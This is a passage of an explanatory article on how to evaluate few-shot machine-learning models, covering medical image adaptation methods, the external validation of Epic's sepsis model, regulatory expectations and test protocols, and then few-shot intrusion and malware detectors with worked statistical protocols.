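| CoOp | 50.12 | 40.12 | 54.75 | 47.52 | 66.67 | 62.98 |
| BiomedCoOp | 56.89 | 49.08 | 60.93 | 55.00 | 71.86 | 69.48 |
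| PARA | 58.70 | 53.78 | 62.11 | 57.04 | 76.03 | 73.07 |

With one example per class, adapting BiomedCLIP often made it less accurate. CoOp was about 4 points less accurate than the unadapted model on average and 14 points less accurate on the worst draws. All 13 methods were less accurate than the unadapted model on the worst draws, some only slightly. A hospital with a single labelled image per class would have had good reason to use BiomedCLIP without adapting it.

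With two examples per class, LP++ is 2.5 points better than Tip-Adapter on average but 5.4 points worse on the worst draws. A hospital that will fit one model and can't check it well might sensibly choose Tip-Adapter. With 16 examples, LP++ is better on both measures, and its worst draws are only 3.6 points below its mean.

PARA limits the damage from a bad support set by keeping the unadapted model's prediction and moving only part of the way towards a prediction learned from the images:

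score = text score + η · (image score − text score)

The step η is always below 0.9. To set it, PARA computes two numbers for each class j. The first, δⱼ, measures how far the support images point away from the text description of the class. The second, φⱼ, measures how well the support images agree with one another, and its maximum is the number of images. With C classes,

η = (0.9 / C) · Σⱼ δⱼφⱼ / (1 + δⱼφⱼ)

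If δⱼ is 0.5 for every class, a single image per class gives an η of 0.3, while 16 images that agree perfectly give 0.8. When the researchers removed this mechanism and used the image prediction directly, mean accuracy fell by 2 points and accuracy on the worst draws fell by 4.7 points.

The safeguard lowers accuracy when the unadapted model is poor. On eight classes of bowel cancer tissue slides, the unadapted model, BiomedCLIP, scored 30.43%. The image prediction alone averaged 75.28% over the five support set sizes, but PARA averaged 66.96% because it kept mixing in BiomedCLIP's worse prediction.

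### Results for single datasets

The worst-draw figures in the table are averages over 11 datasets. Kang and colleagues also give results for each dataset, averaged over the five support set sizes. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the unadapted model's accuracy was 66.46%. CoOp's mean accuracy was 69.96%, but it fell to 61.14% on the worst draws. A hospital with an unlucky support set would therefore have lost more than 5 points of accuracy by adapting the model.

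CoOp also had lower mean accuracy than the unadapted model on skin photographs, knee X-rays and retinal scans. It lost more than 20 points on the skin photographs, but accuracy is a poor guide there. Because 67% of the test images show ordinary moles, always answering "mole" would be more accurate than every method in the study.

The study therefore also reports macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines sensitivity with the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight. On the skin photographs, CoOp had a higher macro-F1 than the unadapted model (25.84% against 21.65%), although its accuracy was lower. Neither accuracy nor macro-F1 gives the sensitivity for melanoma, which a dermatologist would ask for first.

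Several features of the experiment probably make its results look better than a hospital's would be. The researchers split the datasets by image rather than by patient, so images of the same patient could be in both the support pool and the test set. Every support set had equal numbers of each class. The results are also averaged over three runs, which leaves out some of the risk to a hospital that, as is usual, trains its model only once.

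### Unequal classes and no spare labels

If a hospital builds a support set from its next 20 patients, it will not get four with each of five diseases. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of support sets that reflect how common each disease is. For a task with C classes and an average of K examples per class, they drew K · C images at random in proportion to the class frequencies, so some classes had many images and others had none.

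Missing classes are a realistic problem. One chest X-ray dataset has 19 classes, so a support set with an average of four images per class has 76 images. A disease that accounts for 1% of the dataset's images has a 0.99⁷⁶ chance, or about 47%, of being absent from the support set.

The researchers also gave the methods no extra labelled images for choosing settings. Earlier medical benchmarks had allowed a validation set as well as the support set, which doubles the number of labels. The researchers improved accuracy more by training a simple classifier on those extra images than by using them to choose settings.

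The table shows results over nine datasets with an average of four images per class. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean sensitivity across classes, in percent.

| Method | Equal classes | Realistic classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted models | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Tip-Adapter | 60.8 | 37.7 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| LP++ | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0 | 60.2 |

Tip-Adapter fell from well above the unadapted models to well below them. Guaranteeing at least one image of every class did not help, and Tip-Adapter then scored 37.4%. This is probably because it adds up a new image's similarity to each stored image, so a class with ten stored images can outscore a class with one.

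SS-Text+, the researchers' own method, relies more on a class's text description when it has few images of that class, and starts from the text alone when it has none. It lost only 2.8 points when the classes became realistic.

Different methods performed well in the two studies. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, where every class had the same number of images, Tip-Adapter was among the steadiest methods, while SS-Text+ averaged only 36.28% on the worst draws with one image per class. The studies used different pretrained models, datasets and scores, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong. A hospital should test a method with the class proportions it expects.

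Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues average their results over 20 draws and do not report the worst results, although realistic draws probably vary more than balanced ones. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same realistic support sets and adds three tasks. A study that used these support sets and reported worst-draw scores would be more useful to hospitals than a study that did only one of the two.

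Medical pretraining does not guarantee that a model will work on a new medical task. Medical-SAM3 outlines structures in medical scans from a text prompt. *Steering to the Point* reports that its Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline, was 0.553 on one set of CT scans and 0.016 on scans of teeth.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

The clearest example of a medical model that fell short of its published score is Epic Systems' sepsis model, which is not a few-shot model. Epic, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released it in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites.

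Independent results were much worse. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one of the studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. At the University of Michigan, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at the chosen threshold, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

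*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites an even wider range of AUCs from other evaluations of the first version, from 0.47 to 0.83. The problem extends beyond Epic. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), the sensitivity of sepsis alerts in emergency departments has ranged from 10% to 100%.

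Some models do match their published scores elsewhere. Patel and colleagues found a combined AUC of 0.79 for Epic's patient deterioration model, almost the same as the company's 0.80. A hospital would have needed local tests to know which of the two models would meet expectations.

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old model at every site. This is encouraging for local adaptation, but the two versions also differ in model type and inputs, so the study can't show how much the adjustment helped.

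The alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still varied widely. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds chosen for each site, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, so the 60% figure doesn't count them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the model gave no useful warning for them, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

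The history of Epic's models shows that accuracy at a few hospitals can be a poor guide to accuracy at the next one, even when a model has learned from large numbers of patients. A few-shot model starts from a pretrained network with the same weakness, and it can also fail because of a bad support set. Epic's history isn't evidence about this second risk, because its models didn't learn from small support sets.

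### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Regulators increasingly want evidence for a stated use rather than a general accuracy figure. In draft guidance published in January 2025 on medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to define the intended use and report performance for relevant patient groups and for different sites and types of equipment.

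The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an independent assessment. The manufacturer's instructions must then state the AI's intended purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The training and test data must also suit the place and setting where the AI will be used. These requirements had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026.

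In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance advising hospitals to find out whether a tool was tested on patients like theirs and to keep monitoring it after they start using it. Patel and colleagues also recommend local validation, as do Wong and colleagues, who note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without it.

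Few-shot learning complicates these rules because every hospital that supplies its own support set creates a different model, which a test of the manufacturer's version doesn't cover. The FDA lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes, including changes that differ between sites, but their plan must describe how they will test each change. For a few-shot product, a sensible plan would specify how to choose the support images, which new cases to test on, and when to reject the fitted model.

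### Too few patients to test on

Results by site and by subgroup are hardest to obtain for the diseases that most need few-shot learning. Suppose a hospital sees 20 patients a year with a rare skin disease. It needs 29 cases without a miss to show that a model's sensitivity exceeds 90%, by the calculation for fresh test cases, and collecting them takes about 18 months. Showing the same for men and women in each of three ranges of skin colour takes 174 cases, or nearly nine years. While the hospital collects these cases, patients depend on doctors who have rarely seen the disease.

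The lack of test cases is a strong reason not to require the same evidence for every disease, but a weak reason to trust a benchmark average instead, because it does not make the model any more accurate. It is better to limit what the software may do until there is more evidence. A detector that catches 70% of cases may still help if its alarms can only add laboratory tests, not cancel them, but it would be dangerous if doctors used it to send patients home.

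Hospitals can also pool their rare cases to estimate sensitivity. The sepsis results show that pooling can hide a site where the model performs poorly, but a few hundred local patients without the disease are enough for each hospital to check whether its false-alarm rate is unusually high or its camera produces unusable pictures.

If a hospital uses a model without adapting it, it can test the model on every labelled case. Suppose the hospital has 30 labelled cases. If it trains on 16 and tests on the other 14, it can only claim a sensitivity above about 81%, even if the model catches all 14. If it tests an unadapted model on all 30 and the model catches them all, it can claim more than 90%.

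However, a thorough test is of little use if the model is bad. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, adapting the model with PARA on 16 examples per class raised mean accuracy from 54.35% to 76.03%. Adaptation is usually worth the loss of test cases when that many examples are available, but with only one or two per class, it is probably better to use them to test the unadapted model first.

### A protocol for one rare disease

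Suppose a network of six clinics wants software to help recognise monkeypox. The clinics see 6,000 patients a year with a new blistering rash, and about 60 of them have monkeypox. A swab can confirm the diagnosis. The network's archive has photographs of 77 different past patients with monkeypox and thousands without it. All the numbers in this example are invented or calculated from these assumptions.

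1. **Write down the intended use.** A nurse photographs the rash of any adult with new blisters. If the software raises an alarm, the nurse isolates the patient and takes a swab. If it does not, the nurse decides as before. The network requires a sensitivity above 90% and accepts false alarms for up to 10% of patients without monkeypox.

2. **Divide the archive by patient.** The 61 most recent monkeypox patients form a locked test set, and the other 16 are available for training. No patient appears in both groups. Testing on the most recent patients imitates real use, in which the model learns from past cases and meets later ones.

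3. **Decide whether to adapt the model.** The network splits the 16 training cases into two groups of eight in 20 different ways. Each time, it adapts the model with one group and compares it with the unadapted model on the other, using the same non-cases for both. If adaptation makes the result worse in more than four of the 20 splits, the network looks for better photographs or leaves the model unadapted. Eight cases are too few to measure accuracy well, but they can expose a very unstable method.

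4. **Freeze the model and the threshold.** The network fits the final model on all 16 cases. It then picks the threshold that flags 10% of 1,000 archived patients without monkeypox, which uses up no rare cases. From here on, nobody changes the weights, the threshold or the instructions for taking photographs.

5. **Run the locked test once.** The model passes if it misses no more than two of the 61 cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 97% has about a 72% chance of passing. If it fails, the network needs new cases for the next attempt, because adjusting the model until it passes on the same 61 would make the test meaningless. Doctors also examine each miss and break the results down by clinic, age, sex and skin colour. If ten of the cases came from one clinic and the model caught them all, the network could claim only that sensitivity there exceeds 74%.

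6. **Run a silent trial.** For six months, the software assesses every eligible patient, but the staff do not see its output. The clinics swab all 3,000 patients, since a case that neither the nurse nor the software suspected would otherwise go unrecorded. With about 30 cases and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the network should expect 27 correct alarms and 297 false ones, or about two alarms per clinic per week. Each clinic sees about 500 patients, so one that has false alarms for 15% of its patients instead of 10% will stand out.

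7. **Apply a stopping rule.** The network ends the trial if the software misses a fourth case among the first 30. This would wrongly stop a model with a true sensitivity of 95% about 6% of the time, and would stop one with a sensitivity of 80% about 88% of the time. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would have a 35% chance of being stopped.

If the software passes, the clinics start using it and keep applying the rule to each new group of 30 confirmed cases. The laboratory reports every confirmed case to the network, which checks whether the software had raised an alarm. This count will miss some failures, because patients without an alarm may never get a swab. Random checks would help very little. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software would miss about six cases a year. Swabbing a tenth of the patients without an alarm would take about 535 swabs and find, on average, fewer than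 one of those missed cases.

The network therefore also watches for changes it can detect without knowing who has monkeypox. It suspends the software at a clinic if the alarm rate there doubles for a month or the clinic changes its camera. It suspends the software at all six clinics if the supplier updates the pretrained model. The software stays off until it passes a test on new cases.

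## Evaluating a few-shot model for threat detection

When a new kind of cyberattack appears, a security team may have recordings of only a handful of incidents, much as a hospital may have only a handful of photographs of a rare disease. Unlike melanoma, however, a kind of attack can become more common because software misses it, since attackers who learn of the weakness can switch to that kind.

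### An attacker can choose the weakest task

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks in each of nine categories, but only 20% in a tenth. Its average detection rate across the ten categories is 87.5%. An attacker who knows about the gap will use the tenth kind of attack and succeed 80% of the time.

Let dᵢ be the share of attacks of kind i that the detector catches, and pᵢ the share of all attacks that belong to kind i. The detector then catches this share of all attacks:

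D = Σᵢ pᵢ · dᵢ

The figure of 87.5% assumes that all ten kinds are equally common. A hospital can estimate its own mix of diseases from its records, and the software's errors will hardly change that mix. In security, pᵢ can depend on dᵢ. If attackers who know about the gap carry out a share q of all attacks, and the other attacks divide evenly among the ten kinds, then

D = (1 − q) · 87.5% + q · 20%

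This comes to 74% if informed attackers carry out a fifth of the attacks, and about 54% if they carry out half. A mean is a good guide when tasks go wrong by chance, which is no longer the case when an attacker is informed. Worst-case rules therefore make more sense for threat detection than for a hospital with hundreds of tasks.

The worst score can still overstate the danger. Attackers may not know which attacks the model detects least well, since companies rarely publish detection rates for each kind of attack. Many attacks are also automated and sent to thousands of targets at once, regardless of which detector each target uses.

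Other defences may stop attacks that the detector misses. If they stop half of them, the attacker's success rate with the tenth kind of attack falls from 80% to 40%. A second detector trained on the same few recordings would help less, because it would probably miss many of the same attacks.

Attacks also differ in how much they benefit the attacker and harm the victim. If a successful attack of kind i is worth vᵢ to the attacker, the expected gain from one attempt is vᵢ · (1 − dᵢ). Suppose the tenth kind is worth 1 and one of the other nine is worth 20. The expected gains are 0.8 and 1.0, so the attacker expects to gain more from the kind that the detector catches 95% of the time. An attacker also can't always substitute one kind for another, since flooding a shop's website with traffic, for example, does not steal its customer records.

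### Published scores for few-shot intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for signs of attack. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviews 21 studies of few-shot systems of this kind published since 2022, selected from 1,358 records. Fifteen of the studies report an F1 score. The best F1 in each ranges from 0.700 to 0.999, and 12 of the 15 reach at least 0.900 on at least one dataset.

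These scores are a poor basis for ranking the methods. On CIC-IDS2017, the most popular dataset, six studies report F1 scores from 0.673 to 0.995, but they differ in the number of classes, the number of examples and how they prepared the data. Five of the 21 studies do not give the number of examples per class, and most of the 21 provide no accessible source code.

Roszeitis and colleagues advise practitioners to favour convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, that researchers have tested on the standard datasets, because their scores are the easiest to compare. This advice is sensible for choosing a research baseline but a weak basis for buying a detector. None of the 21 studies in the review tested a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, so they don't show how it would perform on an unfamiliar network. The review also gives scores for whole datasets,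 so readers have to check the individual studies to find which kind of attack a detector catches least well.

### Results for each kind of attack

*Few-Shot network intrusion detection based on prototypical capsule network with attention mechanism* (Sun, Wan and colleagues, 2023), one of the 21 studies, reports an accuracy of 98.88% on eight classes of traffic. About 84% of the samples are harmless, so the researchers warn against relying on accuracy and also report an average F1 of 0.952. The review seems to have swapped the two figures, since it lists 0.988 as the F1.

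They compared their detector with two earlier ones on the four rarest kinds of attack in their data. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector identified correctly:

| Attack | PBCNN | Siamese capsule network | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts in web pages | 54% | 83% | 96% |
| Infiltration of the network | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Password guessing on websites | 18% | 93% | 100% |
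| Malicious database commands | 29% | 39% | 95% |

PBCNN identified 91% of infiltrations but only 18% of password-guessing attacks. The new detector performed much more evenly across attacks. Its lowest F1 score among the four attacks was 0.889, for password guessing, because one in five of its alarms for that attack was wrong.

The perfect scores are based on only about 28 password-guessing attacks and 23 infiltrations, judging by the percentages. By the calculation for fresh test cases, catching all of them shows only that sensitivity exceeds about 90% for password guessing and 88% for infiltration. The study also uses "few-shot" loosely. The dataset has 114 to 241 samples of each rare attack, so the detector probably learned from about 90 or more of each.

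*Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model* (2020), which predates the period of the review, comes closer to the usual meaning of few-shot. A Siamese network takes two records of network traffic and measures how similar they are. The researchers trained one on normal traffic and all but one kind of attack, then introduced the missing kind without retraining. To classify a record, the program compared it with a random example of every class, repeated this five times and took a majority vote. These are the results with five classes of equal size:

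| Dataset | New attack | Accuracy over all classes | New attacks identified correctly | New attacks labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Server overload (Hulk) | 80.8% | 95.1% | 1.3% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Server overload (Slowloris) | 81.1% | 67.1% | 9.6% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Password guessing, remote login | 81.3% | 73.0% | 15.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Password guessing, file transfer | 82.5% | 70.0% | 8.6% |
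| KDD Cup'99 | Denial of service | 76.7% | 40.3% | 26.4% |
| NSL-KDD | Denial of service | 78.0% | 78.9% | 9.9% |

In the four tests on CIC-IDS2017, overall accuracy varied by less than two percentage points, while the share of new attacks identified correctly ranged from 67% to 95%. The new attack is one of five equally common classes, so a 28-point difference on it changes overall accuracy by less than six points.

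If the program mistakes one kind of attack for another, it still raises an alarm. On KDD Cup'99, it identified only 40% of the new attacks correctly but labelled 26% as normal, so about 74% would have raised an alarm. The last column matters most to a team that only needs a warning, while a team that responds automatically to each kind of attack also needs the program to identify the kind correctly.

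Adding a new attack can also make the program worse at recognizing an old one. In the NSL-KDD test, the program had trained on probes (scans for weak points), but it identified only 43% of them correctly and labelled 55% as the new attack. False alarms were also very common, with between 12% and 28% of normal traffic setting one off on CIC-IDS2017.

The results also don't reflect the risk of an unlucky support set. For every record, the program drew new comparison examples from a pool containing half the recordings of the new attack. A real team would have the same five recordings every time, and they might be unrepresentative.

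Detectors trained without few-shot learning can also detect some attacks much better than others. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested one such detector, E-GraphSAGE, in *3D-IDS*. Its F1 was above 90% for floods of traffic from many computers, but below 20% for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly listens in on a connection. The researchers attribute the difference to how well the measured features of each attack stand out. A detector may therefore need other measurements, not just more examples.

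### Malware families

Malware is software written to do harm, and analysts sort it into families of related programs. These families vary greatly in size. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 3.2 million harmful and harmless files, with 6,787 malware families. Twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer.

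Researchers trained a classifier to recognise 2,358 malware families. It named the right family for 67.97% of files, but its macro F1, which weights every family equally, was only 0.437. Weighting families by their number of files raises the F1 to 0.666. The classifier did much worse on the average family than on the average file, and the researchers think the main reason is a lack of training data for small families. Any families in the test that the classifier had never learned would have lowered the macro F1 further.

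Some families in this study had only about ten training files, but it is not a few-shot study. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study few-shot classification in *MALMIXER*. Their method learns from a few labelled files and many unlabelled ones, and creates artificial examples by mixing the features of similar files. In their largest test, they labelled 1% of the files, including at least one from each of 296 families.

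*Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (Lokhande, Di Troia and colleagues, 2026) turned files into images and averaged the predictions of 15 classifiers. It used 1,000 files per family, so it is not a few-shot study either.

| Test | Families | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2024 | 2,358 | 67.97% | 43.71% |
| MALMIXER, 1% of files labelled | 296 | 64.31% | 45.70% |
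| Same data, ordinary classifier, all files labelled | 296 | 86.93% | 60.36% |
| Lokhande and colleagues | 17 | 80.18% | 80.27% |

In the MALMIXER data, the gap between accuracy and macro F1 was about 27 points with all the labels and 19 points in the few-shot test. A large gap shows that results differ between common and rare families, and is therefore not a sign of few-shot learning.

A small gap between accuracy and macro F1 does not mean that a classifier does well on every family. Lokhande and colleagues tested 100 files from each family, which makes the two measures almost equal, yet F1 ranged from 0.69 for the Agensla family to 0.99 for DCRat. F1 can also hide whether a classifier misses files from a family or wrongly assigns other files to it. The classifier recognised 98% of files from the Seraph family, but about 40% of the files it labelled Seraph belonged to other families.

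Li and colleagues say that their method is not meant for small malware families. When a lot of new malware arrives, analysts can label examples of the large families first and let the classifier sort the rest. This is a reasonable way to save analysts' time, but it is less reasonable to rely on the same classifier to recognise a particular rare family.

Naming a malware family is also a different task from detecting malware. A separate detector trained on EMBER2024 caught 94.48% of malicious files while flagging 1% of harmless ones, and it would still flag many files that had been given the wrong family name.

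### Why balanced test sets flatter detectors

In *A Hybrid Approach to Malware Detection*, Andam, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained a few-shot detector for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They applied MAML, which learns good starting weights, to compressed descriptions of each file's behaviour. With five examples of each class, the detector caught 935 of 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly flagged 88 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 92.35%, and 91% of the samples it flagged were malicious.

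Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on a real computer, so most alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of a rare disease. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about 1% of this detector's alarms would be correct.

The paper takes its high F1 and Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), another summary of right and wrong answers, as proof that the detector copes with unequal classes. The test had equal classes, so it cannot show this. The following figures are a new calculation from the same error rates:

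| | Half of files malicious | One file in 1,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91.4% | 1.1% |
| F1 | 0.924 | 0.021 |
| MCC | 0.847 | 0.094 |

At the same sensitivity, half of the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about one harmless file in 1,070. A test with 1,000 harmless files is too small to establish that. Even with no false alarms, it would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%, or one in 330.

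For each number of examples, the figures add up to one test set of 2,000 files, so they appear to come from a single support draw. The paper does not report results by ransomware family, although the dataset covers well-known ones such as LockBit, Ryuk and WannaCry, so the 65 missed samples could have come from many families or mostly from one.

### Benchmark faults and change over time

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. One mistake is ignoring how rare attacks are. Another is data snooping, which means letting information from the test data into training. In a mild example of data snooping, Andam and colleagues scaled each feature by its lowest and highest values in the whole dataset, apparently including the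 test samples. This probably made little difference, but someone using the detector in practice could not include future files when scaling the features.

Some datasets contain errors, and a detector can get a high score by learning them. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined CIC-IDS2017, the dataset on which F1 scores ranged from 0.673 to 0.995. They found faults in how its creators had simulated attacks, extracted features and labelled the traffic. They had to rebuild or relabel more than a fifth of the records.

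Random splits cause another problem, because they put files from the same malware family in both the training and the test set. To measure the effect, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, trained a detector on one family at a time and tested it on 183 others. They used the results to build easy, medium and hard tests in which no family appeared in both the training and the test set. A strong standard classifier scored 99.64% on an ordinary split, 99.08% on the easy tests and 72.80% on the hard ones. The researchers deliberately chose the hard families, so 72.80% is not a forecast for the next new family, but it reveals a weakness that the ordinary split missed.

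A detector trained on the five families that had generalised best caught about 70% of malware on average, but the share it caught varied greatly from family to family.

Attacks also change over time. Li and colleagues trained several few-shot methods on malware from before 2020 and tested them on later files from the same 20 families. These are the accuracies of three of the methods:

| Method | Before 2020 | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
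|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALMIXER | 79.5% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| MixUp | 78.5% | 67.6% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| MORSE | 77.4% | 62.2% | 49.4% | 58.1% |

On files from before 2020, the three methods were within about two points of each other. On files from a few months later, the gap between the best and the worst was 23 points. If the training and test files had come from the same period, the choice of method would have looked almost unimportant.

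New malware families are harder to classify than new versions of known ones. In a test with 30 families, ten of them without any labelled examples, MALMIXER's accuracy was 49.25%. It could not have exceeded about 55%, because the rest of the files belonged to those ten families, which it could not name. Adding one labelled example of each raised accuracy to 70.78%, which is good evidence that quick retraining can help.

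The performance of the detector trained on EMBER2024 hardly declined over 12 weeks. Its AUC was 0.997 on files from the weeks after training, but 0.954 on malware that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. The detector was thus about 15 times as likely to rank a random malicious file below a random harmless one when the malicious file came from this group. These files are a small fraction of all malware, so they barely affect an average over all files, but they are the ones for which a company most needs a second detector.

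### Tests that report each technique

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, testers re-enact the behaviour of a real group of attackers against commercial security products, one step at a time. MITRE publishes what each product detected at each step but does not rank the products or give them an overall score. A buyer can look up the results for the techniques that matter most to their company.

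The round published in December 2025 simulated attacks by Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. It was the first to include attacks on cloud services. Eleven companies took part, down from 19 the year before, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were not among them.

Critics object that companies use the detailed results in advertisements, often counting steps in whatever way gives them 100%. MITRE also announces the groups in advance, so companies can prepare for them. Until 2024, MITRE did not count false alarms in the tests, which rewarded products that flagged almost everything.

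A breakdown by technique also gives imprecise detection rates when each technique has few trials. If a product detects a technique in its only trial, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 5%. The evaluations are good for finding techniques that a product does not cover at all, but they cannot distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 95%. They test finished products, so a few-shot detector that a company fits to its own recordings would need a separate test.

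### A protocol for one new kind of attack

In this invented example, a group of companies shares records of 38 separate campaigns that used a new kind of attack on remote logins. Each campaign was carried out by one attacker over a limited period. One member wants to fit a few-shot detector for its own network, which handles 2 million sessions a day. The probabilities are calculated from the example's numbers.

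1. The security team defines a catch as an alarm within an hour of the first malicious session. It wants to catch more than 80% of campaigns. It would ask for more if the detector were the only defence, but staff also need a second proof of identity to log in. The team can spend 20 hours a month on alarms. At ten minutes each, that allows 120 alarms a month, or four a day, which is one per 500,000 sessions.

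2. The team counts campaigns rather than sessions, because one campaign can leave thousands of nearly identical sessions. Like the clinics in the monkeypox example, it trains on the oldest cases, here eight campaigns, and locks away the 30 most recent for testing.

3. It sets the alarm threshold on one week of ordinary traffic, about 14 million sessions, so that 28 of them set off an alarm. Analysts check all 28, in case one is a real attack. The team then counts alarms in a different week. If there are more than twice as many, it looks for the cause before going on.

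4. The team runs the locked test once. If the detector misses no more than two of the 30 campaigns, the team can claim with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 80%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 95% has an 81% chance of passing, and one with a sensitivity of 90% has a 41% chance.

5. It breaks the result down by target. Suppose ten campaigns were against email, ten against file storage and ten against the payroll system. These groups are too small to show a high sensitivity in any one of them, but if both misses involve payroll, the team treats this as a possible gap that an attacker could exploit. It asks authorised testers to stage 20 more attacks on an isolated copy of the payroll system. The team reports these separately, because attacks staged by the same people tend to resemble one another, and it keeps the breakdown private.

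6. The new detector runs alongside the existing one, so that old alarms cannot disappear. If it has to replace the existing detector, the team first repeats the tests for every older kind of attack.

7. The detector then runs on live traffic for a month. The company expects about one real campaign a month, so the trial reveals almost nothing about sensitivity. It does show whether the number of alarms is manageable. With a sensitivity of 90% and 120 false alarms a month, about one alarm in 134 would be right. The team has to decide whether that is worth 20 hours of work.

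8. Every month, testers stage ten attacks, mostly of the forms that the detector has handled worst. If it misses three or more, the team collects new examples, retrains it and tests it on campaigns it has not seen. A detector that still catches 90% of these attacks would fail this check in 7% of months, and one that has fallen to 50% would fail it in 95% of months.

A hospital would switch off a diagnostic model that failed such a check, because doctors might trust its wrong answers. The security team has reason to leave its detector running, since it still catches some attacks, but the team stops relying on it and restricts remote logins until a new version passes.
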